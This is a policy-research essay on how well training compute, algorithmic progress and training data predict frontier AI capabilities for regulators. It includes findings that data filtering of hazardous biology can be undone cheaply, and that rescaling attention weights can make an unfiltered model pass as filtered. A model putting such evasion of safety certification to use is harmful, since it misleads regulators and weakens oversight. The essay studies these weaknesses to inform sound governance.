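Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though each question has only a few fixed answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why. The study used twelve benchmarks and five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, and measured how closely the result on each question followed compute at each step of the scoring.

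On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Comparing that probability with those of the other available choices reduced the share of questions with such a strong correlation to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

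Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 5% to 25%. The model is better at predicting the correct text but now gets the question wrong. To forecast accuracy, researchers would also need to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think this may be possible.

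### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, had no trend or jumped suddenly. Small changes in the experiment could change the pattern. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. In another case, no trend appeared because the models were tested over too narrow a range, so some of the irregular results may be due more to the experiments than to the skills being tested.

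Other researchers have had more success under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-curves. However, the network needs earlier scores and detailed losses from the model in question, which a developer has but a regulator with only a compute total does not.

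Training data seems to explain much of the difference between these results. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a research review, loss tracks capability closely across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stays the same. But developers use different data, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost identical losses can perform quite differently.

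In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that a model with a given amount of pretraining compute is likely to reach after post-training, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and tested over 2,000 more. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve intended to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute.

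At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reached 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on difficult mathematics problems. The researchers then fitted curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models that scored below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models scored above the curve more often.

The stability is useful, but compute explains only part of it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curves missed their intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points on newer models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not depend on compute.

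### How much do models with similar compute differ?

Single benchmarks become less informative once leading models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch's *Included benchmarks* page. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score has no meaning by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

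*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method does not assume a relationship between compute and performance, so researchers can use the index to test whether compute predicts capability. Missing data makes this difficult. According to a discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

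Evidence suggests that models trained with similar compute can differ a lot in capability. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), scores on two benchmarks rose with compute, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones that had used the same amount. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accelerated by 90% around April 2024. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

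The best measurement of the spread comes from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, or 45% among models from ten major developers. The developer's identity explained another 14% to 34%, depending on the sample. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th.

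Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, far more than the 32% above. The two figures are compatible because the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed differences in efficiency, whereas many of the other models had similar amounts of compute. But the frontier result is based on a breakdown of only two top-scoring models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The researchers also calculated compute from parameters and tokens, so they left out most of the computation used for reinforcement learning.

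The ECI has limitations too. A highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field, which would be a problem for a regulator worried about, say, a model built for biology. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of about 152 to 158, which is a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page announced a new statistical method with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

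### What parameter and token counts add

Two developers can use the same compute to train very different models. The table applies the corrected scaling law to Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical small model. The last column shows the compute needed to run each model, which is proportional to its number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Compute to run, relative to the small model |
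|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.00 | 40 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 10 |
| Imaginary small model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.03 | 1 |

Gopher had too few tokens for its size. According to the formula, a balanced model could have reached the same loss with about half the training compute. The small model has too many tokens for its size, but its developer might choose it anyway because it is only slightly worse than Gopher and takes one-fortieth of the compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that training a smaller model for longer can make more sense when many people will use it.

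The prediction for the small model is rough, because 14 trillion tokens is far beyond anything in the original experiments. Still, the formula can correct a misleading compute figure. Of the two small models in the European Commission's worked examples, the one with 600 million parameters used about 70% more compute than the one with 3.8 billion, but its predicted loss is higher, at 2.27 compared with 2.10. Its parameter penalty alone is 0.43, and extra tokens cannot reduce it. The developers used different data, so the exact losses are unreliable, but a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would probably get the order wrong.

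Parameter count also gives some indication of which abilities to expect. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores a model with 13 billion parameters could reach. On difficult mathematics, the estimate rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models still scored clearly higher. Small models seem to have much less room for facts than for methods of reasoning.

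### What a regulator can infer from scale

Compute predicts a single model's score only within a wide range. Suppose a typical model from a given developer, with a given release date and amount of compute, scores 50% on MMLU-Pro. Under Mertens and colleagues' estimates, the 41-fold spread in efficiency means the middle 80% of such models would score between about 35% and 65%. That is precise enough for the first filter that Heim and Koessler propose, but too imprecise to show that a particular model is safe or dangerous.

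Low compute is a fairly good reason to doubt that a model has broad expert knowledge, because the most that low-compute models know has increased slowly. It is weak evidence that a model is bad at mathematics, and I would be similarly wary of using it to rule out other skills that developers can improve by training on checkable answers.

Predictions are more reliable for a whole generation of models than for a single model, because the quirks of individual models partly cancel out. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute would raise a typical MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 69% with no change in methods. If the leading developers all plan runs of that size, officials can expect a broad improvement and prepare for it, but they can't tell from compute which skills will improve most. The same arithmetic ability appeared at five times as much compute in LaMDA as in GPT-3,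 so tests for a dangerous skill should begin well below the scale at which anyone expects it.

A regulator can also use these curves to notice when its assumptions are out of date. If a curve is meant to lie above 98% of models but 10% of new releases exceed it, developers have probably found a better way to use their compute. A regulator can keep the curves current without testing every model. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget by choosing carefully which models to test.

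## How fast do better methods lower the compute a capability needs?

Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. A tenfold fall takes about five years at the lowest estimate and less than seven months at the highest.

Researchers usually call the fall in compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress, although most of their estimates also include the effect of better training data. They express it as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new training recipe matches an old one with a third of the compute, the gain is three. Some researchers estimate gains by fitting a trend to published models, and others train models with old and new recipes and compare the results.

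### Fitting a trend to published models

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and added time to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = (A/Nᵅ) × e⁻ᵍᵗ + (B/Dᵝ) × e⁻ʰᵗ

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. g and h describe how quickly better methods shrink each penalty when N and D stay the same. A year of progress therefore lowers the loss as much as some increase in N and D would. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so multiplying those two increases gives the equivalent gain in compute. The researchers left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

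After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which later writers usually round to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices for open models found about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware.

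The method has serious weaknesses. Developers used more compute at the same time as they improved their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption may have biased the result. He cited researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

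A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the least compute any model has needed to reach it so far, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Scher did this at many levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using Epoch's compute estimates and a combined benchmark score from the company Artificial Analysis. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 60-fold fall per year. According to Ho's review, the median slope was 16-fold and Scher's overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

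Each of these lines passes through only a few models, so one release can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a fivefold gain per month, or 244-million-fold per year.

### Retraining old and new recipes

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems and have produced much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with newer components replaced by older ones and measured how much more compute they needed to reach the same loss. Individually, most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from the earlier LSTM architecture to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying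 the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target but 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

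Two changes account for 88% of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and adopting the better balance of parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended contributed a factor of 3.7. If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions came from developers applying a few inventions at ever larger scale. However, the evidence is thin because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in its slope would change the total considerably.

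Better data may matter more than better architectures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained all 49 combinations. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave a 15-fold gain over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

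Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which can absorb poorer text. They also point out that much of the work on architecture has kept very large training runs from failing. This helps frontier developers but saves almost no compute in a small experiment. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* separately estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

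Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. It is higher partly because it includes post-training, which these experiments omit. He finds the number hard to explain, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and a tenfold annual gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, even though their architectures are not radically different. He thinks much of the difference comes from better data, including synthetic data and distillation, and from gains that grow with scale.

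### How a fixed threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025 would take 10²⁵ by early 2027 and 10²⁴ by early 2029. By early 2027, a developer could train a model with that capability using a tenth of the compute in California's definition.

| Estimate | Data and method | Annual fall in compute needed | Uncertainty | Time for a tenfold fall |
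|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023; scaling law with a time term | 2.7-fold | 1.8- to 6.3-fold (95% interval) | 2.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods from 2012–2023, retrained at small scale and extrapolated | 2.1-fold | Sensitive to the LSTM curve | 3.1 years |
| Patel and Han | 49 combinations of recipes and datasets, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49- to 1.65-fold (one standard deviation) | 5.1 years |
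| Scher | Lowest-compute model at each capability level | 60-fold | Best guess 20-fold; 2- to 200-fold (80% interval) | 7 months |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement based on published estimates | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold (80% interval) | 1 year |

The rate that matters for a threshold is how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing capability. Distillation helps them catch up, though it does little to extend the frontier. The retraining experiments leave distillation out, which is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously despite their noise.

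The calculation is much more believable for a fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP than for a fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁰. Ho and colleagues found no convincing evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by adopting every modern method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained about 20-fold in efficiency from a decade of better algorithms, far less than one near the frontier.

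The leading developers have also been increasing their compute, so a fixed threshold still covers most of their strongest models. It misses models from other developers who reach last year's capabilities with less compute. Lowering the threshold may not always be the right response. Heim and Koessler note that officials might need to raise it if covered models prove to be low-risk, or if cheaper computation brings many small companies under the rules. Regular updates may not be enough either. Epoch AI argues that they could account for more efficient pretraining, but that developers now rely on new training stages with different returns to compute, which no single correction would capture.

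### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. It estimates how much compute the older methods would have needed to produce the same model.

Suppose a law set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, with 2023 as the reference year, and a developer trained a model in 2026 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If better methods raise effective compute 1.57-fold a year, three years of progress multiply the model's compute by 3.87, to 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. At threefold a year the result is 5.4 × 10²⁶, and at tenfold it is 2 × 10²⁸, both above the threshold, so the developer's legal position would depend on which study's estimate the regulator used.

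A regulator could settle this by fixing an official rate, but effective compute would then have no advantage over a falling threshold. Multiplying every model's compute by three each year is equivalent to dividing the threshold by three. A fixed rate would also treat all developers as equally efficient, although Mertens and colleagues found that even models from a single developer can differ 41-fold in efficiency.

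To measure a particular model's efficiency, testers would have to choose a reference training recipe and use it to train models of several sizes. They would then fit a curve of performance against compute and estimate how much compute the reference recipe would need to match the model being tested. For a frontier model, that would be far more compute than they could afford, so the answer would again depend on extrapolation.

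The choice of reference model can also determine the measured efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary dense transformers. Both calculations are correct, and a developer would have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

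Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. It does poorly on the criteria in California's SB 53, because a developer could not easily calculate it in advance and an outsider could not easily check it. It seems more useful for reviewing a threshold each year than for deciding which companies a law covers.

### Tracking progress that leaves little trace

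Large training runs need data centres and a lot of electricity, which makes them detectable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives this as one reason governments can regulate compute in ways they cannot regulate algorithms. A more efficient method may be a few lines of code that a developer can adopt without buying any chips, so regulators would have to track improvements in methods indirectly.

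A government laboratory could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year. Each of their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one Nvidia A100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed could complete in about 22 hours. The full experiment takes many such runs, but a government laboratory could afford them. The results would show how quickly public methods were improving, and officials could use them when reviewing a threshold.

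Such a test would miss whatever developers keep secret, as well as most post-training. Officials could ask companies to run their private recipes at the same small scales, but the results might not hold at larger ones. Some methods that look unimpressive in small experiments work well in large ones, while others work well only in small ones. Ho's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

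Developers could instead report their efficiency gains in confidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for several related indicators, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. A company could also use this system to report how much compute its current recipe needs to match the performance of its recipe from a year earlier. These reports would cover secret methods, but companies would choose different baselines and benchmarks. Officials who multiplied the gains from separate innovations would overstate the total, as the gap between 7.9 and 21.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment shows. Industry totals would also hide a sudden advance by one developer.

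*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also recommends tracking how developers divide their compute between activities. A rising share for research could give early warning of faster progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest regulating the split. One of their tentative proposals would require a company to use perhaps 70% of its compute to serve outside users and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures.

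The share of compute a company uses for research can mislead without the total. If a company doubles its compute and cuts the research share from 50% to 40%, its research compute still rises by 60%. Compute figures also don't show whether the experiments worked or how much the company learned from its rivals' papers. Research compute is also becoming harder to distinguish from compute that serves customers, because AI agents doing research use inference compute just as a customer's chatbot does. An auditor would need workload logs to tell them apart.

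### How much of the research do AI systems do?

If AI systems take over more AI research, efficiency could improve faster than any historical trend suggests. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The following month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) proposed giving the federal government visibility into the automation of AI research and the models that companies use internally.

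The most detailed outside study of a developer so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study.

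The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

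METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. A regulator that watched only training compute would have missed the change. METR measured capability, not efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a capability would become ninefold, or tenfold in just over a year.

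The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is understandable, and it is a good reason to give regulators confidential access.

Anthropic's reports show why a regulator would learn more by asking a company for its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, with a range, than by asking whether it has passed a limit. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks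 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Staff surveys are easier to run, but their results are hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

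Records of completed work depend less on opinion. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July finding that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But coding is only part of research, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

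Evaluators can also test models directly on research tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. These tests measure what a model could contribute to research, but a company may use the model for much less, or may have a stronger one that the evaluators have not seen.

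Companies also describe AI's contribution in different terms, so their reports are hard to compare. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Developers could use it to report which tasks AI helps with, although someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each one.

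## What does training data reveal about capabilities and risks?

Training data reveals more than compute does about which subjects a model can handle, but less about its overall capability. When researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models and kept training compute the same, the models became worse at predicting viral mutations but no worse with other proteins. This makes training data useful to a regulator worried about a particular danger. But developers have no agreed unit for data quality, and anyone who can retrain a model can often cheaply restore knowledge left out of the original data.

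### Which facts can developers record?

Developers can take most of these facts from their own files and training logs.

| Fact | How to measure it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Training log | Developers split text into tokens differently |
| Repetition | Tokens processed divided by unique tokens | The rule for what counts as a duplicate |
| Sources | Tokens drawn from each source | "Web pages" can cover almost anything |
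| Languages and modalities | Language classifier; file types | Pages in several languages; no standard token for images or sound |
| Code and science | Repositories, journals and topic classifiers | Code and papers copied into ordinary web pages |
| Synthetic data | Logs of generated text | Unlabelled machine-written pages; human text that a model has rephrased |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Number of tasks, subject, grading method, attempts per task | One template can produce thousands of similar tasks |

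A token count can include a lot of repeated data. One model might process 10 trillion different tokens once, while another processes the same 250 billion tokens forty times. The usual compute formula counts 10 trillion tokens for both, but the second model had far less information to learn from.

Developers also change the data mixture during training. For the largest model in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), code and mathematics made up about 7% of the main dataset, but mathematics alone made up 30% of the data in a later stage. An average over the whole run would hide this change, so developers should report shares for each stage.

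For reinforcement learning, a list of tasks is more informative than a token count, because the model generates most of the tokens itself. A developer that adds thousands of tasks on finding software flaws has chosen to improve that skill, even if those tasks make up a tiny share of the text the model has processed.

### How much does data quality matter?

DataComp-LM is a benchmark for comparing training datasets while keeping the model and training compute fixed. Li and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose which pages to keep, train a model with standard code, and run it on 53 tests.

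At one scale, every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, using about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. On a core set of 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy, models trained on four well-known public datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9. Li and colleagues used a simple classifier to keep the 10% of pages that most resembled written instructions and popular explanations. A model trained on those pages scored 41.0.

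The difference was larger with more training. Li and colleagues trained one model of about 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens of their filtered dataset and another on the same number from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. The model trained on the filtered dataset scored 50.8% on the MMLU exam, and the other scored 37.3%. A model trained on half as many tokens of the filtered dataset still scored 38.3%. Exam questions copied into the training data don't seem to explain the higher score, because it did not fall when the researchers removed passages that overlapped with MMLU.

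A regulator could not have predicted these results from a list of the datasets' sources. The best of the four public datasets came entirely from Common Crawl, while two of the others also included sources such as Wikipedia. In a smaller experiment, adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code raised the weakest dataset's core score by 2.2 points but lowered the best dataset's by 1.2. Human judgements of quality were also of limited use in choosing pages.

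The sources of training data are more informative about a model's strengths. Models trained only on the filtered web pages were relatively weak at code and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to their focus on language understanding. They added specialised datasets before training their largest model. The share of code in the training data therefore gives some indication of whether a model can program, but not how well.

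Data quality has no standard unit, so a regulator could ask developers to train a small standard model on a sample of their data and report its scores. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data and found that results for models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results for models with 6.9 billion. The test would be cheap because each small run takes about 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

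But if careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, as Patel and Han suspected, results from small models may not hold for frontier training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports that suspicion. It reports experiments suggesting that quality filtering may be unnecessary when compute is plentiful and data is limited. The models benefited even from documents with their words shuffled.

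These findings are compatible because the value of a dataset depends on the compute available. A developer that has only enough compute to process a small part of the web should choose the best part, but one that can process all of it several times loses useful information by discarding pages. A single quality score would therefore be misleading.

### Can developers prevent a capability by removing data?

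If removing certain text from the training data also removes a capability, a record of whether the developer used that text is an indicator of the capability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms that appear in papers on potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final training stage and restored some of the harmless ones.

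The test of hazardous knowledge covered topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on the original multiple-choice version, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. On that version, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in performance from filtering on ordinary tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

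The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training methods withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in them, although it quickly undid the post-training protection of the other models.

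O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such run costs about $50. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and questions came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 making its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

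Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data, which lets a developer keep a news article but drop its one sentence about a disease. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a roughly 30-fold cut in compute. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

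A regulator that knew only the training compute could not tell these models apart. The result also suggests that an estimate of how much data was filtered should come with a description of the method, since the same dataset led to very different outcomes.

### How long does the effect last?

Estimates of how much further training it takes to undo data filtering vary widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of tokens from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as a short novel, the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many tokens.

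Much of the gap probably comes from the use of different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A model can get better at predicting papers by learning their style. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) controlled for this in its experiments, because a lower loss could partly reflect familiarity with citations and section headings. A regulator that asks whether the effects of filtering survive further training should therefore specify how capability is tested.

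Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make filtering harder to undo. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text, which had little effect on its performance on general text. Restoring its medical performance then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still a small amount of training.

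Relearning speed is also an imperfect test of what a developer removed from a model's training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some attention parameters in the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, without changing its outputs, made it relearn hazardous material more slowly than the filtered model. A developer could use this rescaling to make a model trained on hazardous material look as though it had been trained without it.

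Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request can emerge from ordinary text. Image models show a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained on 1.5 million real images that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time in tests. Further training on only safe images made the models less safe.

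### Why is biology the strongest case?

Biological databases label sequences by species and family, so a developer can identify and remove viral proteins far more precisely than it can remove "dangerous chemistry" from web data. Specialised biological models are also small, so compute is a poor way to identify the risky ones.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Training the largest took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below even the lower threshold of 10²³ that a since-revoked US order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

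In one test, extra compute helped mainly where the models had relevant training data. The models ranked mutations by their effects, and researchers compared the rankings with laboratory results, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data was unfiltered, but by only 0.071 when the researchers had removed all viral proteins from it. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

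The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while influenza's family showed almost none. A regulator who knew only that a developer had removed viral proteins could therefore overestimate the protection against a particular virus. Maiwald and colleagues also stress that predicting mutations is not the same as being able to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind.

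The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the removed sequences fully restored the largest model's average performance for less than $80, using at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.4% of the original training compute. The sequences are mostly public, so an outsider would not have to pay to create them. A developer can prevent this kind of retraining by keeping its model's parameters private, so a filtering record is much stronger evidence for a closed model than for a downloadable one.

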